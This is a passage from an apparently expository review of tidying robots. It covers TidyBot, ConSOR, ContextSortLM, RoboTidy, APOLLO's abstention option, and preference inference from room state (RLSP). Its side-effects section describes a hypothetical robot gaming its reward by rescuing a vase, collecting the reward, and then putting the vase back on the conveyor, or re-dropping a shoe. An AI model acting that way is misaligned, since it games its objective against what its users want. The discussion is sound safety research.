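On two of the three tests, summarizing the examples did worse than simply showing them. The differences are too small, compared with the variation between models, to show that summarizing does harm, but the 13-point advantage it had in 2022 did not reappear. Wu and colleagues had linked that advantage to the finding that language models answer better when they write out intermediate steps. Newer models may need less of this help.

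In the Housekeep version, the artificial user's preferences need not follow any broader pattern, so ten examples may reveal little about where the other objects belong, however well the model summarizes them. TidyBot's benchmark, by contrast, always supplies two examples for each receptacle, which makes the intended rule much easier to find.

### The robot trial

Wu and colleagues then tested the method on a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot cleared eight real scenes three times each, with ten objects on the floor each time, for a total of 240 objects. Before each scene, it received examples of where things should go and whether to place them gently or toss them. The language model summarized both kinds of examples in the same way.

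The robot put 85.0% of the objects in the right receptacle. This figure is the product of the success rates at four stages:

$$
0.925 \times 0.955 \times 1.00 \times 0.962 \approx 0.850
$$

| Stage | Success rate (%) | Objects still on track |
|---|---|---|
| An overhead camera finds the object | 92.5 | 222 |
| CLIP chooses the right category | 95.5 | 212 |
| The language model chooses the receptacle and how to handle the object | 100 | 212 |
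| The robot completes the movement | 96.2 | 204 |

Wu and colleagues describe the 96.2% as a share of all the objects the camera found. But the counts are whole numbers only if the 96.2% is a share of the 212 objects that CLIP also classified correctly, which is how the table shows it.

Half of the 36 failures happened because the camera missed the object. The language model scored perfectly, but its task was easier than in the benchmark. CLIP had already sorted each object into one of the summary's categories, so the model only had to look up where that category went. The researchers also programmed the receptacles' positions in advance and used markers on the robot to track it from above. Even so, the trial showed that a few written examples could guide a real robot through the whole job, at 15 to 20 seconds per object.

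### Why TidyBot cannot learn restraint

Every result so far concerns where objects should go. In both the benchmark and the robot trial, each object has a correct receptacle, and the task is only to identify it. Before the robot receives any examples, Wu and colleagues have already decided which objects should move, because they define tidying as moving every object on the floor to its proper place.

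That decision is reasonable for many rooms, since most things on a floor don't belong there. In the invented living room, TidyBot would put away the mug and the shoe, which are the only things on the floor, and ignore everything else, including the misplaced remote and novel. Unlike the robot in that example, it would disturb nothing. But it would leave the jigsaw alone only because the jigsaw was on a table.

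Suppose the family does the jigsaw on the rug instead, and the summary covers dishes, shoes and books. The overhead camera detects the jigsaw, and CLIP has to assign it to one of those three categories because, as Wu and colleagues note, it always gives an answer. If "books" is the closest match, the robot will grip the middle of the jigsaw and carry a few pieces to the bookshelf. It will then return for more pieces, because it keeps going until it detects nothing on the floor.

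Each example is a pair $(o, r)$, an object and the receptacle where it goes, so the owner could add a hundred more and still have no way to say that an object should stay where it is. The robot also can't treat the examples as a complete list of what to move, because the summary is meant to extend them to objects the owner never mentioned.

### Adding a "leave it" option

The obvious repair is to list leaving an object alone as one more destination. For the living room with the jigsaw on the rug, the prompt might then contain these examples:

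```
receptacles = ["kitchen sink", "shoe rack", "bookshelf", "leave it"]
pick_and_place("used mug", "kitchen sink")
pick_and_place("shoe", "shoe rack")
pick_and_place("novel", "bookshelf")
pick_and_place("half-finished jigsaw", "leave it")
```

The robot's program would also need two changes. It currently picks up an object before doing anything else with it, so if it treated "leave it" like any other destination, it would break up the jigsaw and then put the pieces back on the rug. It also always goes to the nearest object, so after leaving the jigsaw alone, it would consider it again, possibly forever, unless it remembered what it had already decided to leave.

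A programmer can make these changes easily, but getting the right rule from the example is much harder. At least five summaries fit what the owner did with the jigsaw, and they lead to different decisions about other things on the floor. Suppose the owner wants the robot to leave a half-built Lego castle alone but put away a boxed jigsaw, some scattered toy cars and a half-eaten sandwich. Mistakes are in bold.

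| Possible summary | Lego castle | Boxed jigsaw | Toy cars | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the half-finished jigsaw | **Move** | Move | Move | Move |
| Leave jigsaws | **Move** | **Leave** | Move | Move |
| Leave toys and games | Leave | **Leave** | **Leave** | Move |
| Leave anything unfinished | Leave | Move | Move | **Leave** |
| Leave projects somebody is still working on | Leave | Move | Move | Move |

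The first summary is too narrow. It protects only the object the owner mentioned, so the robot can still take the castle apart. Wu and colleagues report that their system's most common summarizing error was listing the examples in this way instead of generalizing from them. "Leave toys and games" is too broad, and would leave most of a playroom's mess on the floor. "Leave jigsaws" is both too broad and too narrow, because it protects a boxed jigsaw that needs putting away but doesn't protect the castle.

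The model might also drop the exception. In the paper's illustration of handling preferences, a person places a yellow shirt and a black shirt but tosses white socks and a dark purple shirt. The summary is to place shirts and toss socks, so the robot would place the purple shirt, contrary to the example. This may be a slip in the illustration, but it shows what can happen when the model summarizes examples with a short rule that covers most of them. The error hardly matters for a shirt, but a summary about toys could just as easily leave out the jigsaw.

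Further examples could rule out some of the wrong summaries. If the owner adds that a boxed jigsaw goes in the games cupboard, neither "leave jigsaws" nor "leave toys and games" still fits. The most useful examples would be pairs of similar objects that the owner treats differently, such as a boxed jigsaw and an unfinished one. Most people wouldn't think to supply such pairs unless prompted.

The owner could also correct the summary directly, since it is an ordinary sentence. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested their system, which learns written rules from conversation, with 30 people, and 96.7% agreed that the rules represented their preferences. Those rules were about kitchen choices, though, and it is hard to foresee every object that a rule like "leave toys and games" would cover.

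Even the last summary in the table, which gets all four objects right, would be difficult for TidyBot to use. The method works well for storage because people often store things by kind, and CLIP can recognize objects from a noun such as "shoes". The things people want left alone may have no kind in common, like the vase, reading glasses and charging phone in the example room. A model that summarized them by kind might produce a rule that phones stay where they are, and the robot would then leave a phone that somebody had dropped on the floor. The phone in the example should stay because it is charging, so the owner would have to mention that, the summary would have to include it, and CLIP would have to detect it.

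CLIP was poor at such distinctions. Wu and colleagues found that it often failed to treat a phrase as a unit, so the label "white socks" could match almost anything white. Similarly, "half-finished jigsaw" might match a closed box with the completed picture on its lid. A current vision-language model would probably tell a half-finished jigsaw from a closed box.

A rule to leave something alone may also be temporary. A family may keep its shoes on the same rack for years, but the jigsaw needs protection only until somebody finishes it or gives up. TidyBot summarizes a person's examples before it starts cleaning and cannot detect when one of them is out of date. Hyk and Saisubramanian's system revises its rules but also assumes that the preferences themselves stay the same. When the family finished the jigsaw, somebody would have to tell the robot that the puzzle could go back in its box.

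## Reading the existing arrangement as evidence

A room that a family has lived in for years contains hundreds of examples of where things go. Researchers call the objects already in place scene context. A robot can use them to work out where a new object should go, such as placing a new box of oatmeal on the shelf with the cereal. It can also use them to work out what people would mind having changed. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy hallway, people have probably been taking care to walk around it.

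Both inferences treat the room's arrangement as evidence of what its residents want, but a tidying robot has to find the parts of that arrangement they don't want.

### Continuing an existing system

In *ConSOR*, Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023) gave a simulated robot containers that already held objects, and a table of objects to put away. The robot had to work out how somebody had been sorting and continue in the same way. The same objects can fit several schemes, so small clues matter. In one scene, the main clue was a spoon stored apart from the other kitchen items. This would be odd if the person were sorting by category, but it makes sense if they were sorting by how people handle things, since a spoon has a long handle and the other items were round and deep.

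ConSOR describes each object with a list of numbers. The list combines the meaning of the object's name, taken from a public database of everyday knowledge called ConceptNet, with the container it is in and a number that distinguishes it from other objects of the same type. A neural network looks at all the objects together and converts each list into a new one. During training, it learns to give similar lists to objects that share a container in the finished arrangement, and dissimilar lists to objects that don't. To place a new object $x$, the system compares its list $l_x$ with the average list $\bar{l}_c$ of each container $c$ and picks the closest match:

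$$
\hat{c} = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; l_x \cdot \bar{l}_c
$$

Because the network considers the whole scene, it can put a pen with a pot in one room and keep them apart in another.

The researchers generated about 8,000 finished arrangements of 38 household objects, using four sorting schemes, and removed objects at random to create unfinished ones. The table gives the percentage of test scenes in which every object ended up in the right container.

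| Sorting scheme | ConSOR | Collaborative filtering | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type of object | 99 | 89 | 36 |
| By shop category | 99 | 93 | 41 |
| By how people handle the object | 98 | 90 | 40 |
| One of everything in each container | 100 | 0 | 4 |

ConSOR had to infer the scheme, while Abdo and colleagues' collaborative-filtering method received it in advance. That method failed completely on the last scheme because it relies on which pairs of objects belong together, and this scheme requires identical objects to go in different containers. ConSOR also scored between 91% and 100% on types of object it had never seen.

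These results are so good partly because software generated the test scenes from the same four schemes as the training scenes and followed each scheme perfectly, while real shelves are less consistent.

ConSOR learns from the objects already in containers, treating them all as correctly placed and everything on the table as needing a place. Ramachandruni and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction is easy to make for a bag of new groceries but harder for misplaced objects in a living room. In the invented living room, the TV remote is on the windowsill. A robot that took this as deliberate might treat one person's lapse as the household's rule and put a new game controller there too.

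### Adding a person's past arrangements

Two of ConSOR's developers later tested it on real people's arrangements using PARSEC, the benchmark from *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. Each of the benchmark's 72 participants arranged six sets of objects in one of 15 simulated environments, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. For each test, the researchers removed some or all of the objects from one arrangement. The system had to put them back, given any objects that remained and the person's other five arrangements. Placement accuracy is the share of removed objects that the system put on the same surface as the person had.

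People's preferences were more flexible than the rules in earlier benchmarks. In the paper's illustration, a participant puts peanut butter on different shelves in different arrangements but wants it near the bread. A summary that mentions only one shelf would misrepresent this preference.

The researchers built ContextSortLM to handle such cases. A language model first writes rules for each past arrangement, much as TidyBot does, and merges them into one structured list, in which an object can have several acceptable places. Next, the system writes the current contents of the shelves as lines of code, adds the list, and has the model complete the code for the new objects. The model can then use what is already on the shelves to choose among the acceptable places.

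| System | Past arrangements used | Uses the current scene | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five | Yes | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | Five | Yes | 0.53 |
| TidyBot | One, chosen at random | No | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | None | Yes | 0.37 |

ConSOR's accuracy fell to 0.31 when it was tested on a kind of environment it hadn't seen in training. The drop from its own benchmark is larger than it looks, because the earlier scores counted whole scenes and these count individual objects.

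The researchers conclude that combining past arrangements with the current scene works better than using either alone. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the current scene. TidyBot received only one of the five past arrangements, and ConSOR is a small specialized network, whereas the other three systems use GPT-4.

An accuracy of 0.59 also understates how many placements the person would accept, because it counts only the shelf they used that time as correct. The researchers therefore had 108 people study a participant's past arrangements and judge which systems' results matched that participant's preferences perfectly. Depending on the type of environment, the raters said ContextSortLM's did in 38% to 61% of their judgments, compared with 21% to 27% for TidyBot's. The raters were guessing at a stranger's preferences, and some wrote that they couldn't tell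 what the preferences were.

ContextSortLM does badly in crowded environments, even though their shelves provide the most evidence. It relies too heavily on its summary of past arrangements and sometimes groups objects that have little in common. It is also sensitive to misplaced objects in those arrangements, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge.

The current scene can also contain misplaced objects. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, which presents the system APOLLO, tests systems on computer-generated rooms with deliberate mistakes. When two of the ten objects already in the room were misplaced, ContextSortLM's accuracy fell only from 0.243 to 0.229. Its accuracy was already low, so the small drop may mean that the system was making little use of the scene rather than recognizing the mistakes.

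### Learning rules from full containers

*RoboTidy* applies a similar idea to images. The robot scans the containers in a room and their contents, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, turns the images into rules for placing new objects. The system chose an acceptable container for 94.6% of new objects with two example objects per container, and for 92.7% without examples.

Knowing what the containers already held added only about two points, probably because the researchers decided which containers were acceptable using general criteria, such as function, safety and hygiene, that would apply in most homes. The smallest version of the model they tried did almost as well as the largest, which also suggests that most of the answers were easy to guess. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well a robot can learn an unusual household's habits from the contents of its cupboards.

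### Why an object is where it is

A robot that copies an arrangement without knowing the reason for it can easily copy the wrong feature. If there is a frying pan on the stove, the owner may want cookware kept together near the stove, in which case the next pan belongs on the stove too. But the owner may have left the pan out because they use it every morning, and then the next pan belongs in a cabinet.

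In their study of four reasons for placing objects, described earlier, Fashae and colleagues also measured how strongly people's rating of each reason was associated with their satisfaction with the result. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of being more satisfied were three times as high when the rating was one standard deviation higher.

| Reason | What it means | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
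| Spatial practicality | The object fits the layout of the room | 3.01 |
| Habitual convenience | Things in frequent use are easy to reach | 1.90 |
| Semantic coherence | Things that go together are near each other | 3.10 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | The object is where most people would expect it | 1.62 (not statistically significant) |

Systems like ConSOR mainly learn which objects go together, which is closest to semantic coherence. Semantic coherence was strongly linked to satisfaction, but participants said layout and convenience had guided them more. A robot can see the layout on its first visit, but to learn which things people use every day, it would have to watch the room for longer or be told.

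The researchers also built a planner that scores an arrangement $X$ as a weighted sum of the four reasons:

$$
R(X; w) = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m f_m(X)
$$

Here $f_m$ measures how well the arrangement satisfies reason $m$, and $w_m$ is how much the person cares about that reason, according to their questionnaire. For four participants, the planner put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the person had put them. It did worst for the participant who weighted all four reasons equally. Four people are too few to tell how well it would work in general.

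Participants often disagreed about where things should go. Fashae and colleagues measured the agreement between two people's arrangements $A$ and $B$ as the number of placements they shared divided by the number of different placements in the two combined, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. The average was 0.27. If both people placed every object, that corresponds to agreeing on roughly 43% of them. Agreement was higher in the kitchen than in the living room, where fewer objects have an obvious place.

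In half the tasks, participants started from an existing layout and changed it to suit themselves. Their results were about as varied as when they started from nothing. An arrangement is therefore good evidence only about the people who made it or have chosen to keep it. For example, a robot that studied the layout of a newly rented, furnished apartment would learn more about the landlord's preferences than the tenant's.

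### Objects with fixed places and objects that drift

An unusual location is more informative for some objects than for others. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to rate how consistently they put 15 common objects in the same place, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets averaged at least 4.3. Phones, water bottles and notebooks averaged 3.8 or less, and the other eight objects fell in between.

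The researchers wanted to help robots find lost objects. Their system predicts which room an object is in by mixing a general prediction with one based on the resident's personality. If $\rho$ is the object's rating, the personal prediction gets a weight of

$$
\alpha(\rho) = \frac{4.3 - \rho}{4.3 - 3.8}
$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The system therefore ignores personality for a toothbrush and relies on it fully for a phone. In simulated homes, the personal prediction by itself raised accuracy from 47.8% to 61.0% for the drifting objects and made almost no difference for the fixed ones. The homes' daily changes came from a language model trained on the survey, however, so these figures may say as much about the simulation as about people. When participants compared the two predictions directly, they preferred the general one even for drifting objects, though by a smaller margin.

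A tidying robot could use the same ratings as a rough guide to which objects to move. A toothbrush on the sofa is almost certainly misplaced, but the robot can infer very little from a phone on the sideboard, because people put phones down everywhere and pick them up again.

But a rating doesn't identify the fixed place. Most people who rate blankets highly are probably thinking of a bed. In the invented living room, the folded blanket's fixed place is over the sofa arm, so a robot that took it to the bedroom would be wrong every time.

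### What an unbroken vase reveals

All these systems use the room's arrangement to decide where an object should go. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses it to infer what a robot should avoid changing. In the paper's main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot can still see that Alice has been living in the room without breaking the vase.

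To turn this into an algorithm, the researchers represent Alice's preferences as a list of weights, $\theta$, one for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. They assume she usually, but not always, chooses actions that serve those preferences. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^Q$, where $Q$ is the total reward she can expect after taking it, so she rarely chooses an action that gives up much reward and is equally likely to choose any of several equally good ones.

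The robot sees only the state $s_0$ in which it starts. It doesn't know what Alice did during the previous $T$ steps, so it adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led to this state:

$$
p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h \in H(s_0)} P(h \mid \theta), \qquad P(h \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)
$$

Here $H(s_0)$ is the set of all pasts $h$ that end in $s_0$. In each past, $p(s_{-T})$ is the probability of the first state, $\pi_t$ is the probability that Alice takes action $a_t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the weights that make $s_0$ most likely, with a preference for small weights.

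For example, suppose Alice can cross the room equally quickly by going left, going right, or walking straight through the spot where a vase stands. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route a third of the time. If she does care, and breaking it lowers her reward by 3 units, the routes have weights of 1, 1 and $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. She then goes left or right 48.8% of the time each and hits the vase only 2.4% of the time.

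Treat each crossing as a separate choice. After two crossings, four pasts leave the vase intact: left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right. Their total probability is

$$
4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.44 \quad \text{if she doesn't care}, \qquad 4 \times 0.488^2 \approx 0.95 \quad \text{if she does.}
$$

An intact vase is therefore about twice as likely if Alice cares. After ten crossings, the probability that the vase is intact is 0.78 if she cares and 0.017 if she doesn't, so it is 45 times as likely to be intact if she cares. An intact vase is stronger evidence that she cares the longer it has survived in a place where somebody could easily have broken it.

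If none of the routes passed the vase, it would stay intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing about it. A carpet on one of the routes is also uninformative, because walking on it leaves no trace.

### Penalizing side effects

The main alternative doesn't try to learn what Alice wants. It gives the robot a general reason to avoid side effects, meaning changes that the task didn't require and that people may not want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at each step:

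$$
r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})
$$

The penalty $d$, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state $s'$, so it depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

The robot's starting state is an obvious choice, but it gives the robot a reason to prevent other people's changes too. The researchers illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where the robot takes a dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it. At home, such a robot might hide the last slice of cake so that nobody eats it.

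Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates a different problem. Suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. A tidying robot with this baseline could likewise put a shoe on the rack, collect its reward, and return the shoe to the floor.

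Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot then receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. The comparison also includes later effects, because a vase that the robot has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact and would break only afterward.

The measure of change matters as well. If the penalty depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states of the world have become harder to reach:

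$$
d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)
$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(s; x)$ is how easily the robot can reach state $x$ from state $s$. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so each one adds to the penalty. In simple simulated worlds, this measure avoided the problems with the sushi and the vases when the researchers combined it with the step-by-step baseline. So did a related measure, attainable utility, which tracks how well the robot could still achieve various other goals.

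Relative reachability is useful for tidying because it penalizes changes the robot can't undo more than changes it can. Moving a mug off the floor incurs a small penalty because the robot can put it back, while breaking up a jigsaw incurs a large one if the robot can't put it back together. But the robot can also return reading glasses to the side table after putting them in a drawer, so the penalty for moving them is no larger than for moving the mug, even though their owner would mind more. The penalty doesn't depend on which reversible changes people want. It also discourages irreversible changes that people do want, such as throwing out an empty juice bottle.

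### Comparing the two approaches

Shah and colleagues used gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares, to compare RLSP with simpler penalties and an early version of relative reachability. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted.

| Situation | Follows instructions only | Penalizes any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the robot's route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
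| A fragile toy train moves around the room | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alice has begun collecting apples in a basket | No | No | No | Yes |
| The train needs a battery, and the robot's task includes keeping it running | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| The train needs a battery, but nobody has mentioned it | No | No | No | Yes |
| The vase is on the robot's route but was never near Alice's | No | Yes | Yes | No |

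The robot that penalized any change broke the train to stop it moving. The apple and battery examples show the main advantage of learning from the room. When RLSP found two apples in a basket that had started empty, it inferred that Alice wanted apples there and collected more. When a battery was missing and the train was running, RLSP inferred that using batteries was fine, whereas a general penalty treats using up a battery as damage.

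RLSP failed with the distant vase for the reason we would expect from the small example. The robot was given Alice's exact starting point, and from there she would never have gone near the vase, so its survival was not evidence of her preferences. When the robot instead treated every starting point as equally likely, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The algorithm also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, almost any preferences could explain what it observes. If the estimate is too long, the algorithm still learns what not to break, but it gets worse at learning what she wants done. For example, if she has collected two apples and the algorithm assumes she had a hundred steps to do it, it would infer that she doesn't care much about apples.

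These were small, artificial worlds. The researchers gave RLSP a hand-written list of features and a complete model of what each action does. The algorithm also had to consider every possible state, and a real living room has far too many states for that.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of these restrictions. Their version, Deep RLSP, learns the features by itself. It also learns to run events backward, guessing what somebody probably did just before the present state, and what they did before that. It then starts from the imagined past and simulates forward, using its current guess about the person's preferences. The difference between the two simulations shows how to improve the guess:

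$$
\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big]
$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ is the list of features at time $t$. If the robot wrongly thinks that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward simulation ends with a broken vase, while the backward one has to end with the intact vase the robot actually sees. The algorithm then raises the value of an intact vase.

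Deep RLSP worked on simulated robots with continuous movements. In some cases it could imitate a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single snapshot, though the snapshot included the speed of every joint. It still needs a simulator, and Lindner and colleagues did not test it on household scenes. They also point out that if Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, its state doesn't show how clean he would like it to be, and a better algorithm would not change that.

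### When part of the room is wrong

Bob's room is the normal case for a tidying robot. Methods for avoiding side effects assume that the room is mostly as people want it, so leaving it alone is usually safest, but tidying assumes that some of it is wrong.

Shah and colleagues recognize a version of this conflict. The preferences RLSP infers usually favor keeping the room as it is, while the robot's task normally requires changing something. They add the two together, using a number to set how much the task counts. As a possible improvement, they suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from the conditions she was trying to preserve, such as not breaking vases. This would help a robot on its way to a door more than one that is tidying, because deciding what to preserve is most of the work of tidying.

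If the robot in the invented living room assumed that everything was where people wanted it, it would leave the jigsaw, the glasses and the other four correctly placed objects alone. It would also leave the mug and shoe on the floor, the remote on the windowsill and the novel on the sofa. If it assumed that anything away from its usual place was wrong, it would move all four misplaced objects back, but it would probably also box up the jigsaw and put the glasses in a drawer.

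Neither assumption has to cover the whole room, because some objects are better evidence than others. Somebody must have joined hundreds of pieces to make a half-finished jigsaw, so it is strong evidence that somebody wanted it. A mug on the floor is weaker evidence, since somebody may have put it down and forgotten it. RLSP can already use the first kind of evidence, because it works out what people must have done to produce the state it observes. It is less well suited to the mug because it models Alice as making reasonable choices. If she has had plenty of time to pick up the mug and hasn't, RLSP will tend to infer that she doesn't mind it being there.

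### Evidence that could separate mess from intention

A robot that stays in a home sees the arrangement change over time, and those changes can distinguish between explanations that fit a single snapshot equally well.

| Object | Reason to leave it | Reason to move it | What the robot could watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe under the table | Somebody keeps it there | It belongs on the rack | Whether the shoes are usually on the rack overnight |
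| Novel on the sofa | Somebody is reading it | Somebody forgot it | Whether the bookmark moves |
| Reading glasses on the side table | Their owner wants them within reach | Their owner put them down and forgot them | Whether they come back to the same table every evening |
| Jigsaw on the table | The family is working on it | The family has given up | Whether the picture is growing |

A history of where objects have been is the most direct help. If the robot has seen the remote on the TV stand on twenty evenings and on the windowsill once, the windowsill is probably a mistake. The same history would show that the glasses belong on the side table, even if most households would keep them elsewhere. It could also reveal routines, such as a regular evening chess game, that give the robot a reason to leave things out for a while.

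The past arrangements in PARSEC can't provide this kind of evidence, because participants arranged separate sets of objects, with no record of when anything moved or how long it stayed. ConSOR uses only the arrangement at a single moment. Neither was meant to detect mess, but a robot could combine their methods with a longer record, so that it wouldn't treat a remote seen once on the windowsill as an example to copy.

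How long an object has stayed somewhere is harder to interpret, because the robot has to know something about the object first. A mug that appeared ten minutes ago may still be in use, which is a reason to wait, but after three days nobody is likely to be drinking from it. For a vase, three more days in the same place make it more likely that people want it there.

The residents' own tidying may be the best evidence, because it shows what they chose to leave when they had the chance to move it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when people tidy a room they remove 80% of the objects they don't want there and 5% of those they do. If the glasses have stayed on the side table through two rounds of tidying, the evidence that their owner wants them there is

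$$
\frac{0.95^2}{0.20^2} \approx 23
$$

times stronger than the evidence that they don't. This is the same reasoning as with the vase, except that the robot counts only the occasions when somebody was actually putting things away. It would no longer mistake Bob's lack of time for a preference, because a week in which he did no tidying would count for nothing.

Even this evidence can mislead, because people tidy around things that belong to somebody else and put off decisions about things they no longer want. A jigsaw left in place through four Sundays of tidying, with no pieces added, may be a project the family still cares about, or one that nobody wants to be the first to give up on.

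## Deciding that an object should not be put away

Even after watching the family for months, a robot could act on what it had learned about the jigsaw only if it had the option of leaving an object alone. TidyBot's examples have no "leave it" answer, and ConSOR and ContextSortLM choose a surface for every object they receive. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Sam Collin and Ali Ayub present APOLLO, a placement system that can decide that an object should not go on any surface in the room. They test it on their own benchmark, APOR, and score that decision separately from the choice of surface.

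### An "unplaced" outcome

The task extends PARSEC's from single pieces of furniture to whole rooms, and the robot can again learn from five of the user's past arrangements. If $S$ is the set of surfaces, the robot chooses for each object from

$$
S^+ = S \cup \{\text{UNPLACED}\}
$$

Collin and Ayub use the term "abstention" for choosing "unplaced". This choice means the object, such as a frying pan among bathroom items, does not belong in the room as this user wants it arranged.

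Recording enough real people making such choices would be difficult, so the researchers had a language model, Google's Gemma 27B, generate the choices instead. It simulated ten types of user, with three users of each type and five rooms per user. It arranged each room six times, using up to 20 objects each time, which gave 900 arrangements. About half of the objects suited the room. Software drew the rest from the full catalog of 581, so there were usually many objects to leave out. The user types range from Cluttercore, who covers every surface with objects, to Exclusionist, who is selective about what to keep in the room.

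### Scoring surfaces and referring close calls

One of APOLLO's two parts is a small embedding model, which the researchers train from scratch for each user and room. It represents each object and surface as a list of 32 numbers. During training, software removes up to six objects from one of the user's past arrangements, and the model learns where they belong.

To judge a surface $s$, the model first describes it in its present state:

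$$
v_s = E_s(s) + c_s + \alpha_s\, g
$$

Here $E_s(s)$ is the learned description of the surface itself, $c_s$ is the average description of the objects already on it, and $g$ summarizes the whole room. The weight $\alpha_s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest of the room matters for this surface. The score for putting object $x$ there is

$$
\text{score}(x, s) = E_o(x) \cdot v_s + b_s
$$

where $E_o(x)$ describes the object and $b_s$ is a bonus that the surface receives whatever the object is. "Unplaced" counts as one more surface, with its own description and bonus. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

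The other part is a language model with the same prompts as ContextSortLM. APOLLO uses it only when the embedding model's two most likely answers, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, are nearly tied:

$$
m(x) = p_1(x) - p_2(x) < \tau
$$

On APOR, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.05. If the embedding model gives a toy a 41% chance of belonging on the shelf and a 38% chance of staying unplaced, the language model decides. At 50% and 38%, the toy goes on the shelf. The same rule applies to a near-tie between two shelves and to one between a shelf and leaving the object out, although people may care much more about the latter.

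### Accuracy at placing and at abstaining

The table separates the objects that belonged on a surface from those that the user had left out. The overall score covers both.

| System | Placing | Abstaining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (ContextSortLM) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Embedding model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The language model was better at choosing surfaces, and the embedding model was much better at abstaining. APOLLO scored between them on both, and its overall score was barely above the embedding model's. Even that small lead may be overstated, because Collin and Ayub chose the threshold by trying different values on saved predictions and do not mention using separate scenes for this. The language model was Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, so its 0.22 is poor evidence of how well current models would abstain.

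APOLLO referred 57% of APOR's objects to the language model, which cut the estimated time per case from 20.3 seconds to 11.6. On PARSEC, where every object has a surface, it referred only 23%. Its choice of surface there matched the person's 61% of the time, compared with 59% for either of its parts alone.

Every system did worse in rooms with more complicated furniture. Between the simplest third of APOR's rooms and the most complicated third, APOLLO's accuracy at abstaining fell from 0.51 to 0.38, and its overall score fell from 0.41 to 0.33. In the most complicated rooms, the embedding model alone had a slightly higher overall score, 0.34. The language model's accuracy at abstaining was only 0.16 in those rooms, so APOLLO was referring close calls to a model that rarely abstained.

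The misplaced objects that the researchers planted in some scenes hardly affected APOLLO. Its overall score fell from 0.327 to 0.324 when one of the five objects already in the room was in the wrong place, and from 0.359 to 0.354 when two of ten were. The robot didn't have to notice or correct these errors, so they could lower its score only by misleading it about where to put other objects.

### What a robot that always abstained would score

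A robot with no model could simply leave every object unplaced. It would be right about the objects the user had left out and wrong about all the others, so its overall score would roughly equal the share of objects left out, which Collin and Ayub publish for each profile. The match is approximate because they average their scores scene by scene, and the published shares may weight the scenes differently.

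| Profile | Organizes by | Always abstain (approx.) | Language model | Embedding model | APOLLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusionist | Keeping only selected things | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Room | The room's context | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Taxonomic | Strict categories | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Efficient | Efficiency | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Thematic | Themes | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
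| LowReach | Low and middle surfaces | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| HighReach | Height | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Ladybug | Repeated patterns | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Frequency | How often things get used | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Cluttercore | Dense display | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

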